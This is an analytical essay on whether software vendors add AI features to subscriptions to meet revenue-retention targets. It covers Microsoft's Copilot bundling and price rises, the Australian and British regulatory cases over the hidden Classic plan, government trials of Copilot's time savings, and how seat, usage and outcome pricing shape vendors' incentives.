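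Most customers are not that close to buying E7. For a firm on E5 without Copilot, moving to E7 costs another $39 per user, or 65%. Directions on Microsoft expects E7 to appeal mainly to people who already use Copilot and AI agents heavily, or soon will, and sees the Copilot module's modest sales as a warning for E7.

E7 can matter to Microsoft's revenue even if few people move to it. At a firm with 1,000 people on E5, the July price rise of $3 per person brings in another $3,000 a month. Microsoft would get about the same from moving 77 of them to E7. A higher tier can therefore produce as much expansion revenue as a general price rise while most users notice nothing, and the people who move are more likely to want what they are paying for. The July rise also narrowed the price gap between E5 and E7, because E7 stayed at $99.

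Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 E7* lists launch discounts of 10% to 20%. At 20% off, E7 cost $79.20, less than the $87 list price of E5 and Copilot together at the time. A firm that had already bought both could have moved up to E7 and paid Microsoft less during the promotion. Microsoft's revenue from that firm would rise again only when the discount ended, if the firm was still on E7 by then.

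### Taking the cheaper plan away

A vendor can also raise revenue by withdrawing a package that customers would rather keep. Microsoft's plans for home users are the best-documented case, because two regulators have looked into how Microsoft presented them. The method would work just as well on businesses, particularly small ones without a purchasing department.

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in other countries the following January. In Australia, the yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. Prices rose similarly in the United States, from $69.99 to $99.99 for Personal and from $99.99 to $129.99 for Family.

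Subscribers who didn't want Copilot could switch to a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price. Microsoft describes Classic as a static product that will receive no more AI updates and that it will eventually discontinue. Once it does, subscribers who want a comparable plan will have to pay more for the one with Copilot.

If every Personal subscriber had to choose between paying A$159 a year and leaving, Microsoft could lose 31% of them and still collect as much revenue as before. Few products that people use for their letters, accounts and schoolwork would lose that many customers over an extra A$50 a year, because switching costs are high.

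### The Australian case

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that Microsoft's emails and a blog post misled about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal into believing they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. None of these messages mentioned the Classic plan, which kept the old price without Copilot. Subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

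The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a Personal plan for A$109 on 19 April 2024. In January 2025, the subscriber received an email announcing AI features and a price increase. A second email, a few days before renewal, gave the new price and explained how to cancel. The plan then renewed at A$159, and the subscriber never learned that the A$109 price was still available.

According to the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, the regulator will argue that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic to get more people onto the more expensive plans. If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed for a year at the higher prices, Microsoft would have collected between A$108m and A$135m more than at the old prices. The actual increase will be smaller, since some subscribers will have left or found Classic.

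An invented example shows why it matters so much where the Classic offer appears. Suppose 10 of 100 Personal subscribers start to cancel, see the offer and accept it, while the other 90 renew with Copilot. Nobody leaves, and the group pays 141% of what it paid a year earlier. If the emails had mentioned Classic and half the group had chosen it, still nobody would have left, but the group would pay 123%. Gross revenue retention is 100% in both cases. Showing the offer only to people who are cancelling keeps them subscribed while the rest pay the higher price.

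Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised to Australian subscribers. It said it could have been clearer with subscribers, not only those who chose to cancel, about the plan without AI. It also offered refunds, but a Microsoft spokesperson told Windows Central that some eligible subscribers had received an incorrect link (*Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*). Cass-Gottlieb welcomed the apology and the refunds, but the ACCC continued to seek penalties and redress in court.

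Microsoft is nonetheless defending the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an account of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft accepts that its emails and blog post left out Classic but disputes that it had to mention it. Microsoft argues that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot did not create a separate product needing separate consent. It calls Classic a "retention offer", which a business would naturally make only to people about to leave. It also relies on its emails' invitation to manage or cancel the subscription, and on a January 2025 blog post that did mention Classic.

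Part of Microsoft's defence suggests that subscription vendors don't turn every addition into revenue. Microsoft says that, apart from exchange-rate adjustments, these were its first price increases for the Australian plans since it introduced them in about 2013 and 2014. If so, home subscribers received roughly ten years of improvements without paying more for them. In explaining the rise in October 2024, Microsoft cited the value it had added over the past decade as well as future innovation. Copilot may have been the occasion, and perhaps the excuse, for a rise that Microsoft could have justified earlier.

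Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have difficulty persuading the court. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer, so a message that lists a person's choices but omits a cheaper one can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The claim that subscribers expect change explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why its emails didn't mention Classic. The logic seems right to me, though the court will have the full emails and evidence of how people understood them.

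The ACCC's case against Microsoft concerns only what the company told home subscribers. If the regulator wins, hiding a cheaper plan would become riskier, but Microsoft could still add AI to a subscription, raise the price and retire the old version, provided it did so openly. Australia's contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) still described the proceedings as current in June 2026, and Maddocks expects a trial by 2027. The contribution also raises a competition concern that the lawsuit does not cover, that a large platform could hinder rivals by bundling its generative AI with a product in which it already has market power.

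Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the same question on 27 July 2026. According to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), it has made no finding and will give its next update by the end of the year. Bristows' *Microsoft Copilot and subscription transparency* explains that British subscribers received the new features automatically, partway through a subscription they had already paid for. At renewal, a Personal plan with Copilot cost £84.99 a year and Classic cost £59.99, according to CMA figures reported by BTW Media. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* describes the concern as disclosure rather than the AI.

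In a separate British proceeding, the CMA proposed on 16 October 2026 to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in business software (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). This proceeding could reach further because the status would allow the CMA to set rules for how Microsoft behaves in that market, which might include how it packages its products.

### What an administrator can refuse

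The administrator who manages a company's Microsoft account usually decides whether staff get a feature. For the July 2026 additions, Microsoft notifies administrators through its Message Center at least 30 days before the change reaches their organisation, but does not ask for consent. Eligible customers will receive the device-management tools automatically and need do nothing, according to Microsoft's instructions.

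To refuse a feature, an administrator therefore has to read the notice, work out which staff it affects, and find and change the setting that controls it, preferably before the 30 days are up. Microsoft provides controls for Copilot Chat and advises E5 customers to review the documentation before Security Copilot arrives, but the number of changes makes them hard to keep up with. Microsoft counted more than 1,100 new features across Microsoft 365, Security, Copilot and SharePoint in a single year, or about 21 a week. A large company can employ someone to follow them, but in a firm of 30 people the administrator may be an office manager with other work to do.

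Turning a feature off doesn't reduce the bill, either. A firm with 1,000 people on Microsoft 365 E3 pays $468,000 a year at the new list price whether or not its administrator disables Copilot Chat. Home users could also disable Copilot, using a setting that Maddocks says was available from January 2025, but only the Classic plan restored the old price.

Businesses could postpone Microsoft's price increase by renewing before 1 July 2026, but to pay less they have to change what they buy. Moving from Microsoft 365 E3 to Office 365 E3 saves $13 per user per month, though the business gives up Windows licences and security tools that it may need. Buying a package without Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, does not avoid the increase, because Microsoft raised those prices by the same dollar amount.

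### What vendors tell investors

Seats sold, as with Microsoft's 3%, are a fairly direct measure of how many existing customers have chosen to pay for AI. Other vendors report dollar amounts. According to *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, reached $1.2bn of annual recurring revenue while growth in the company's core business, sales and customer service software, slowed to single digits. ServiceNow, whose software handles requests to companies' IT and other departments, kept its subscriptions growing at about 19% and raised what Forrester calls its 2026 AI commitment to $1.5bn.

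The Salesforce figures are consistent with the incentive described in the previous section, since a vendor whose older products are growing more slowly has the most reason to sell its customers something new. They are equally consistent with customers moving money from the older products to agents, in which case Agentforce would grow quickly while NRR hardly moved. Distinguishing the two explanations would require Salesforce's total revenue from existing customers as well as the $1.2bn figure.

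Forrester's *The Latest Enterprise Software Earnings Reveals CIOs’ Risks And Leverage*, which covers results for the second half of 2025, finds that a large share of reported AI growth mixes new products with relabelled ones. Vendors include existing tools and rebranded data products in a total they call "AI-influenced revenue". Many AI deals were worth between $100,000 and $200,000, which Forrester reads as a sign that customers were still testing.

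Forrester's summary doesn't identify any vendor as a relabeller or give a figure for the share, and the firm makes its money by helping buyers negotiate. To see how relabelling works, suppose existing customers pay a vendor $100m a year for a database, and the vendor starts counting that money as AI revenue because its new agents read the database. Its reported AI revenue rises by $100m without any new sales.

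Relabeling revenue doesn't change NRR, because the total stays the same, but NRR still includes price rises. An investor who wants to know whether customers are buying AI would do better to look at NRR together with the part of it that came from higher prices and the number of customers who pay separately for AI. Vendors have little reason to disclose how much of their NRR came from higher prices.

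Pressure on vendors to grow can also help customers. Forrester advises buyers that vendors growing by less than about 15% a year face impatient investors and become more flexible in negotiations. Microsoft's discounts on the Copilot module and on E7 suggest that even a very strong vendor will cut prices to get customers using its AI. A customer that takes such a discount should find out the renewal price, because its staff may depend on the product by then. Forrester warns that this dependence increasingly comes from the workflows and permissions a company builds around its AI agents, which are harder to move to another vendor than its data.

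## Do customers want the AI features, or are vendors pushing them?

In January 2026, only about 3% of Microsoft's business subscribers had the full Copilot assistant, which suggested that few customers wanted to pay for it. Six months later, the number of paid seats had doubled. Vendors may be adding AI to subscriptions to meet growth targets, because customers are asking for it, or because they fear losing customers to AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

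If customers want AI features, we would expect them to buy the features separately, use them and renew at full price. If vendors add AI because they fear competition from AI companies, they should offer it cheaply or for free, mostly in products that a chatbot or agent could replace. If they add it to meet growth targets, they should raise customers' bills whether or not customers use it. Most vendors are probably responding to all three pressures, and the evidence can only suggest how much each one matters.

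### Who has bought Copilot?

Microsoft's first published Copilot sales figure was 15 million paid seats among 450 million business subscribers (Foley, 2026). On a July call with investors, Microsoft (2026) put the number at over 30 million and said it had added more than twice as many seats in the latest quarter as in the one before, which implies roughly 10 million or more between April and June. The total was still less than 7% of subscribers (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, 2026). By October, Microsoft had 470 million subscribers (Redmond, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, 2026), but it gave no new Copilot total (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026).

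HSBC committed to 200,000 Copilot seats, and NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff. A customer can refuse the $30 module and keep the rest of its subscription, so these purchases are better evidence of demand than any count of people who received AI in a bundle. The evidence is imperfect because Microsoft offered discounts and some customers got Copilot in the E7 package. The 30 million may include those seats.

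HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, ran its own trials of Microsoft Copilot and then kept buying it. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that HMRC bought 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (October 2026), the chief executive named HMRC among the customers with more than 50,000 licences.

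About half of all Copilot seats are less than a year old, so many buyers have yet to decide whether to renew them. Customers can also want AI without wanting the AI their existing vendors sell. They told Bain that they would rather buy AI from vendors they already use, but Bain thinks most of those vendors have yet to offer anything compelling. ChatGPT has become the app that employees expense most often, according to figures from the software-spending company Zylo cited in *Would you like AI with that?* (Thompson, 2026).

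### How many people use it?

Thompson also says that 36% of people with Copilot access use it, but gives no source or method. He writes for software asset managers, whose job includes getting rid of unused software. The figure could be right, but it needs better support before anyone relies on it.

Microsoft calls usage "high" when more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month, and says customers now reach that level within days of installing Copilot, rather than months. Someone who asks one question a month would normally count as active. Microsoft did not say how many customers pass 80%, so its claim and Thompson's 36% could both be true.

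In October Microsoft reported that daily users of its assistant had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but it did not give the number of users. Part of that growth comes from new seats. If a vendor with 10 million seats and 2 million daily users doubles its seats, and the new people use the assistant at the same rate, it will have 4 million daily users. Judging whether people find the assistant more useful would require knowing daily users as a share of seats.

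The best independent count of Copilot use is small and old. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Copilot licences from October to December 2024. About 70% of them were volunteers, who should have been keener than average. Even so, Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports an average of only 1.14 Copilot actions per user per working day. Use has probably risen since, because the models are much better and Microsoft says conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July 2026.

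Copilot Chat matters more to the question of whether vendors are pushing AI features, because Microsoft includes it in subscriptions without customers having to choose it. Foley reports that Microsoft said in January that "multiples more" people used Copilot Chat than had paid seats. If that meant three times as many, 45 million people were using it, or about one in ten of the 435 million subscribers without the paid assistant. At five times as many, it would be about one in six. Either way, most people who had Copilot Chat weren't using it when Microsoft announced higher prices for most packages and cited Copilot Chat among the reasons.

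Some software buyers resent having AI features included this way. One told Thompson that nearly every renewal now comes with an AI add-in, and that vendors answer objections with "but hey, it's free!" The buyer complained that a useless feature makes work even when it's free. Others said vendors pressed them to renew early and accept AI as part of the renewal. These accounts came from a call for stories about vendor pressure, which probably drew buyers who had experienced it. They show that some vendors push AI at renewal, but not how many customers mind.

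### How much time does it save?

A customer might reasonably buy an assistant that saves its staff time. Several British government departments and Microsoft have tried to measure the saving. The table gives savings per working week, with the daily figures from the two British surveys multiplied by five.

| Trial | Who had Copilot | How the saving was measured | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|
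| UK government, late 2024 | 20,000 civil servants, with no comparison group | Users' own estimates | 130 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions, 2024–25 | 3,549 volunteers and nominees, compared with staff without licences | Surveys of both groups | 95 minutes |
| HMRC, Phase III | 3,000 licences, allocated at random | Users' estimates, adjusted for uneven use and for who replied | About 60 minutes |
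| Microsoft, published 2025 | Over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, in a randomised experiment | Records of software use | About 30 minutes, on reading email only |

Trials with stricter methods show smaller savings. The trials also differ in scope, since the Microsoft figure covers one activity and the others cover many. But people who volunteer for a tool and then estimate for their employer how much it helps them have several reasons to guess high.

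The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, published the most detailed account of how this can happen. DWP (2026) surveyed staff with licences and a matched sample without them, then adjusted statistically for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day. But managers and colleagues had often chosen who got a licence, nobody had measured the work beforehand, and only 48% of licence holders and 27% of the comparison group replied. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in job centres.

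Most of those who had used Copilot wanted to keep it. Half of the respondents recalled being extremely interested in getting a licence, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping theirs. Even if no non-respondents felt that way, that would be 37% of all licence holders. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* reports that 82% in the cross-government trial would not have wanted to go back to working without Copilot. These staff weren't paying for it, but their answers are evidence that at least some users want what vendors are selling.

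HMRC's trial had a stronger design because it allocated licences at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that participants saved 2–3% of their working week after HMRC's adjustments. Among staff who didn't use Copilot, 46% cited worries about security and privacy. Some low use therefore reflects caution rather than a judgement that the tool is useless.

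The Microsoft experiment tracked what people did in the company's programs instead of asking them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, reports that workers who used the assistant spent half an hour less each week reading email and completed documents 12% faster. They most often used it to summarise meetings, yet they spent about as long in meetings as before. Microsoft has an obvious interest in a favourable result, but its estimate is the lowest in the table.

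*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which also uses Microsoft's records to compare workers with and without Copilot, gives one reason the gains are uneven. Before Copilot was introduced, the median worker spent about 15 minutes a week in Word. For half the workers, writing documents faster could save only a few minutes a week. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether the work got better or worse.

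The Department for Business and Trade measured quality as well as speed in its Copilot pilot. *Computing* reports that Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Data analysis in Excel took longer and was less accurate with Copilot, even though users' diaries had suggested it might save time. The department found no evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it hadn't designed the pilot mainly to measure that. These results come from the models of late 2024, and the Excel result in particular may no longer hold.

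Even small time savings can justify Copilot's price. If an hour of an employee's time costs $40, a $30 monthly subscription breaks even when it frees 45 minutes a month for useful work. If the employer buys it for everyone and only 36% use it, the employer pays about $83 a month for each actual user. Each of them then has to save about 29 minutes a week, which is almost exactly the time saved on email in Microsoft's experiment. An employer therefore has a good case for buying Copilot for the people who will use it and a much weaker one for buying it for everybody. Demand can explain why Microsoft has sold 30 million seats, but it doesn't explain well why Microsoft gave AI to 470 million people and raised the price for most of them.

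### Are vendors afraid of the AI companies?

In September 2026, The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Figma (design software) and Workday (personnel software) were offering new discounts on AI products. Their customers had become choosier about AI tools and were tired of pricing changes. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reported that AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic received 8% of the spending in data from Zip, which sells purchasing software.

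The AI companies are also competing on price. Holmes and Muppidi report in *OpenAI Starts Selling ChatGPT at a Discount, Hurting Microsoft* that OpenAI has offered cheaper ChatGPT subscriptions to firms that agree to spend money on its other AI products. PYMNTS reports in *Microsoft Coaches Sales Staff to Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Costs* that Microsoft has coached its sales staff to challenge the two companies on cost and security.

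Lykkegaard (2026), in *Outcomes over Seats*, found that the share prices of almost all listed subscription software companies had fallen over six months, by 30–35% on average, although their 2025 results had been solid. He attributes the drop to investors' fear that AI agents will do the work inside business software and leave few human users to charge for. Bain gives the example of a customer that buys 450 seats instead of 500 and has an agent do the remaining work. If seats had cost $50 each, the vendor would have to raise the price to about $55.60 to collect the same amount.

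Competition of this kind gives a vendor a reason to add AI even if nobody tracks its NRR. A rival's AI makes leaving more attractive for customers, so the vendor may have to add its own just to keep charging the same price. That would explain why Zoom included its assistant at no extra charge.

Competition explains a general price rise less well. A vendor worried about losing customers would hesitate to charge more to those who never open the assistant. Microsoft raised prices for most of its packages, which suggests it did not expect many customers to leave. Discounts are harder to interpret, because a vendor can use them either to fight off a rival or to build later sales. The two motives also overlap, since net revenue retention (NRR) is one of the measures where investors would see customers cutting seats.

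### Why did retention fall while vendors were adding AI?

SBI found that average net revenue retention fell from 110.5% in early 2023 to 107.1% in early 2025, as vendors were adding AI. It should have risen if adding AI reliably earned vendors more from existing customers. SBI's sample grew from 45 companies to 80 over that period, so the added companies could explain some of the fall. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly six in ten companies reported a lower rate than two years before.

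One reading is that the push isn't working because customers won't pay extra for the AI that vendors are releasing. McLaughlin and Bratton report that fast-growing AI products at Salesforce, Workday and the data company Snowflake were not lifting the companies' overall revenue growth. Copilot's 3% in January 2026 fits this reading too.

The other reading is that NRR weakened first, because customers had stopped adding seats, and vendors then pushed AI to make up the loss. In SBI's survey of 118 chief executives in late 2025, the most common plan for meeting their targets was to shift sales resources towards growing revenue from existing customers. About half named new products among their main ways to increase the company's value, and about half named pricing and packaging. If this reading is right, NRR might have fallen below 107.1% without AI, and the vendors with the weakest retention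 should push AI hardest.

SBI itself prefers another explanation, that the AI works and the vendor loses money because of it. If one support worker with an AI assistant can do what used to take three, the customer needs a third of the seats. SBI reports that seat numbers at makers of developer tools have fallen by 15–30% as programmers use AI to write code. The customer gets more out of the software but pays less for it, so NRR falls.

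*The Aggregate Number Is Lying to You* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, offers some support for this. The combined revenue of the 60 listed software vendors it covers grew by about 13%, but growth was uneven. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, grew 28% in its latest quarter. Among customer service software vendors, Sprinklr grew 6.8% and LivePerson shrank by 12%. IDC suspects that new ways of charging for AI are reducing seat revenue faster than AI sales replace it. A handful of companies is weak evidence for that, since LivePerson may be losing customers to better products. Atlassian's growth also shows that AI doesn't have to shrink a company that sells software to office teams.

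SBI's figures stop in early 2025, before Microsoft's price rise and E7. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft had 5% more business seats than a year earlier and, after an accounting adjustment, 18% more revenue from its business cloud subscriptions. Revenue per seat rose by about 12%, and Microsoft gave most of the credit to Copilot, E5 and E7. These figures include new customers, price rises and security tools, so they measure neither NRR nor AI sales alone. But they suggest that a vendor whose customers find it hard to leave can raise their spending in this way, even if the average vendor can't. On the same earnings call, Microsoft admitted to weak sales of its ordinary E3 package.

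A fall in the industry's average net revenue retention (NRR) would fit all of these explanations, so the average can't distinguish between them. Data on individual vendors could. If weak retention drives the push to sell AI, a vendor's NRR should fall before it starts bundling AI or raising prices. If the push is failing, vendors that added the most AI should do no better afterwards than similar vendors that added little. If AI is reducing seat numbers, the customers who use it most should cut the most seats.

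Whether or not customers asked for a feature, how much they use it should matter. SBI and the analytics company QuadSci examined 9,100 renewals, expansions and other commercial outcomes, and attribute about 80% of customers' decisions to how they used the software. Groups of accounts with heavy use had net revenue retention above 100%, while those with little use were mostly shrinking. Customers who have already decided to leave also stop using a product, so low use is sometimes a result of that decision rather than its cause. Even so, a vendor can raise the bill once by bundling a feature nobody opens, but it shouldn't count on that feature to win the next renewal.

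### A comparison with software that isn't rented

A better test of the growth-target explanation would be to compare subscription products with free, open-source or one-off-licence software in the same category. A free word processor, for example, has no NRR to increase. If its developers add AI as quickly as Microsoft and turn it on by default, then user demand or competition is probably enough to explain what subscription vendors do. If they add it later, or leave it off until someone asks, the revenue model looks more important. IDC's comparison covers only listed vendors, and the Copilot trials all concern a single subscription product, so neither provides this test.

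Running costs would complicate the comparison. A company that is paid once for a program can't easily afford to run an AI model for each buyer for years, and a volunteer project may have no money for it, so either might leave out AI that its users want. The fairest comparison would be limited to features that run on the user's own computer, such as transcription or grammar correction with a small model, because these cost the maker almost nothing after release.

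Microsoft could also learn about demand from Copilot renewals. Many of the firms that bought Copilot in mid-2026 will have to renew in 2027, when they will have a year of records on who uses it. If a firm kept the same number of seats without its discount, that would show real demand, provided it could easily have dropped Copilot. If firms instead cut back to the people who use it, that would confirm that much of the first order was pushed on them or bought in the hope that more people would use it.

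## Does charging by use change the incentive?

An employer that buys the $30 Copilot module pays the same for someone who uses it every day as for someone who never opens it. With metered pricing, the vendor would earn nothing from the person who never opens it. The way a vendor charges should therefore affect which AI features it adds and how hard it tries to get people to use them.

### What one more use is worth to the vendor

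Suppose four vendors sell an AI feature that costs them 4 cents in computing per run, and each charges for it differently. The first charges $20 a month for unlimited use. The second charges $20 a month for up to 300 runs and 10 cents for each run after that. The third has no monthly fee and charges 10 cents a run. The fourth sells the feature as an agent that answers customers' queries and charges $1 for each query it resolves. The agent uses ten runs per query and resolves half of the queries. The table shows each vendor's monthly profit.

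| Pricing | One more run | No runs | 100 runs | 600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | −4¢ | $20 | $16 | −$4 |
| $20 with 300 runs included | −4¢ up to 300, +6¢ after | $20 | $16 | $26 |
| Meter at 10¢ a run | +6¢ | $0 | $6 | $36 |
| $1 per resolved query | +96¢ if it resolves a query, otherwise −4¢ | $0 | $1 | $6 |

Until renewal, the flat-fee vendor earns most from customers who pay but never use the feature. Suppose 90% of the people who run it 100 times a month renew, but only half of those who never run it do. The vendor then earns about $173 next year per person in the first group and $120 per person in the second. It does best when people use the feature enough to renew and not much more. Someone who runs it 600 times a month loses the vendor $48 a year, even if they keep renewing.

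A vendor with such customers will want to limit their use. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026), a study of how companies charge for AI, reports that Anthropic announced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans in July 2025. Anthropic aimed the limits at heavy users of its programming agent, Claude Code, and expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Subscribers on the most expensive plans could buy more use at the metered price, which moved their plans from the first row of the table to the second.

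With a quota, the vendor's profit falls to $8 at 300 runs and returns to $20 only at 500. A vendor whose customers stop just short of the limit therefore has a reason to add features that use up the same allowance. Gupta found five companies that let customers spend one pool of credits across several features, including Synthesia, which makes AI video. A Synthesia customer who rarely reached the limit by making videos might reach it once the company adds another feature that uses credits.

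Credits also let a vendor raise its price without changing the price list. If a $20 plan includes 1,000 credits and a task takes 10, the customer gets 100 tasks. If the vendor later raises the task to 15 credits, the customer gets 66 for the same $20. Gupta points out that when computing gets cheaper, a vendor that still charges the same number of credits per task keeps the saving.

Charging by use rewards vendors for heavy use, including use that nobody asked for. Suppose a vendor enables, by default, a feature that summarises every incoming email at a firm of 200 people, where each person gets 40 emails a day, 22 working days a month. That is 176,000 runs a month. At 10 cents a run, the firm would pay $17,600 a month, while a vendor charging a flat fee would spend $7,040 on computing and collect nothing extra. The metered customer would see the charge on its next bill, though, and could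 end it that day by turning the feature off, whereas a flat-fee customer would still owe its fee.

The pricing method also affects how much a vendor gains from a more powerful model. If a new model does the same work in half the runs, a metered vendor loses half its revenue unless customers give it more work. A flat-fee vendor saves on computing. A vendor that charges by result gains when the model is right more often. If its agent resolves seven queries in ten instead of five, its profit on 100 runs rises from $1 to $3.

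### What AI companies' price lists show

In mid-September 2026, Gupta recorded how 75 AI products were sold, using only public price pages and documentation. He works for Stripe but did the study independently and excluded the company from it. Fifty-two of the products came from companies on the *Forbes* AI 50, the magazine's list of prominent AI firms. OpenAI and Anthropic each counted twice because both sell an app to the public and metered model access to programmers. Another 14 were cloud platforms that sell AI services. He chose the last nine for their unusual pricing and left them out of his percentages.

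Of the 52 products from the *Forbes* list, 29 had a public price. Sixteen of these were subscriptions with a usage quota, and seven used a pure meter. Two sold prepaid credits, two added usage charges to seats, one charged by outcome, and only one charged a flat fee per seat, which is still common in office software. The share with quotas, 55%, could be from 41% to 65% depending on how one classifies the borderline cases, but quotas are the most common model under every classification.

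Gupta classified nearly all the products himself. A second person checked 15 of them and agreed with him on the pricing method for eight of the 11 that had public prices. All three disagreements were about which part of a hybrid price, such as a seat fee combined with credits, was the main one. Price pages also omit the rates large customers negotiate, so the study is better evidence of what vendors advertise than of what big organisations pay.

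Gupta concludes that established software companies cover the cost of AI by adding usage charges to their per-seat fees, without changing the price of a seat. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, kept the monthly fee for its Copilot coding assistant and in June 2025 updated its billing for "premium requests" beyond an allowance. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, sold AI as a paid add-on in 2023 and announced credits for its new AI agents in 2026.

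His third example, Microsoft 365, doesn't fit. Gupta lists plans with Copilot built in at $18 to $32 per user per month, which is a flat fee, and Microsoft did reprice its seats, with an increase in July 2026. Security Copilot, with its monthly allowance of computing units, would have been a better example. Gupta's other evidence is a history of ten established companies that began charging for AI between 2023 and 2026. Most put AI in an add-on or a higher tier, and only Notion has publicly moved an AI product from a flat add-on to credits. The ten are companies whose announcements he could date, so they may not be typical. They show fairly clearly that per-seat pricing has survived, but the spread of usage-based pricing is less certain.

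A vendor that charges for both seats and use earns a higher NRR when customers add seats or use the product more, and the extra use doesn't require them to sign a new contract. Heavier use can also prompt a customer to buy a higher plan. If a subscriber moves from Anthropic's $20 Pro plan to the $100 Max plan to get higher usage limits, Anthropic's NRR from that subscriber is 500%.

### Why charging by result has stayed in customer service

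Gupta found only four companies that charge by outcome, and all of them sell AI that answers customer service queries. Sierra, the only one on the *Forbes* list, doesn't publish its rates. Intercom charges $0.99 for each query that its agent, Fin, resolves, with a monthly minimum of 50 queries, or $49.50. Zendesk announced a charge per automated resolution in August 2024. Salesforce's Agentforce charges per conversation, which is closer to charging by use, since the customer pays whether or not the conversation solves the problem. In 2025, Salesforce added the option to pay for each action the agent takes.

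A seller can charge by result only if both sides can see the result, agree on what caused it and check it afterwards. A support query usually has a record and a clear end point, and if no human stepped in, the software probably resolved it. A better memo has no clear end point, and its cause isn't obvious because the person who wrote it also contributed. Gupta suggests code review and the completion of technical support tickets as the next candidates for charging by result.

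Gupta chose three of the four companies for their unusual pricing, so the fact that they are all in customer service is weaker evidence than it would be in a random sample. Private contracts may also differ from public price pages. Gupta cites an Open Future Forum survey of 148 start-up founders in which 24% mentioned outcome pricing. Founders could name more than one method, and some probably described what they hoped to do, but 24% is far above the one product in 29 that he found on those pages.

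Outcome pricing removes the reward for adding features that nobody uses, but it rewards vendors for counting doubtful cases as resolved. If a user gives up and closes the chat, a vendor that counts the query as resolved still gets its dollar. The vendor may also avoid difficult queries. In the example above, each attempt costs the vendor 40 cents and each resolution earns it a dollar, so a query is worth attempting only if the agent has at least a 40% chance of resolving it. The vendor earns more by passing harder queries straight to the customer's staff, even if the agent would have solved a third of them.

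### Anthropic's 900%

The companies that build the models charge mostly by use. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, attributes 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to usage-based charges and 21% to subscriptions. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts that October, when it filed an S-1 to sell shares to the public.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended version puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900% as of 30 September 2026. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, explains that existing customers therefore pay nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Among the established companies in the earlier examples, the highest rates were Axon's 125% and Fastly's 143%.

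When revenue grows this fast, differences in how companies define NRR matter more than usual. Suppose customers who paid 10% of a group's revenue a year ago have since left, and the rest now spend enough to bring the group's revenue to 900% of what it was. If the vendor leaves the departed customers out of the starting figure, as Fastly once did, its NRR is 1,000% instead of 900%.

Anthropic's NRR of 900% is so high mainly because the company was small a year earlier. Its revenue rose about 12-fold, from $1,382m in the third quarter of 2025 to $16,956m in the third quarter of 2026. If the 900% covered exactly those two quarters, customers from a year before would have paid about $12.4bn of the later total and newer customers about $4.5bn. Many of the older customers had probably only been trying the product. A firm that goes from spending $2,000 a month on a trial to $18,000 a month has an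 NRR of 900%, but it adds less revenue than a police department with an NRR of 125% whose monthly payment to Axon rises from $100,000 to $125,000.

NRR also measures dollars rather than customers, so a few large buyers can dominate it. If ten customers each paid $10,000 last year, and nine pay the same this year while the tenth pays $810,000, the group's NRR is 900%.

Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1bn, an average of about $2.2m each, which was 74% of revenue. The rest came from some 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each, slightly less than a year of the $20-a-month plan. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, though none exceeded 10%. Their share seems to be shrinking, from an implied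 29% or so in the first half to about 21% in the third quarter.

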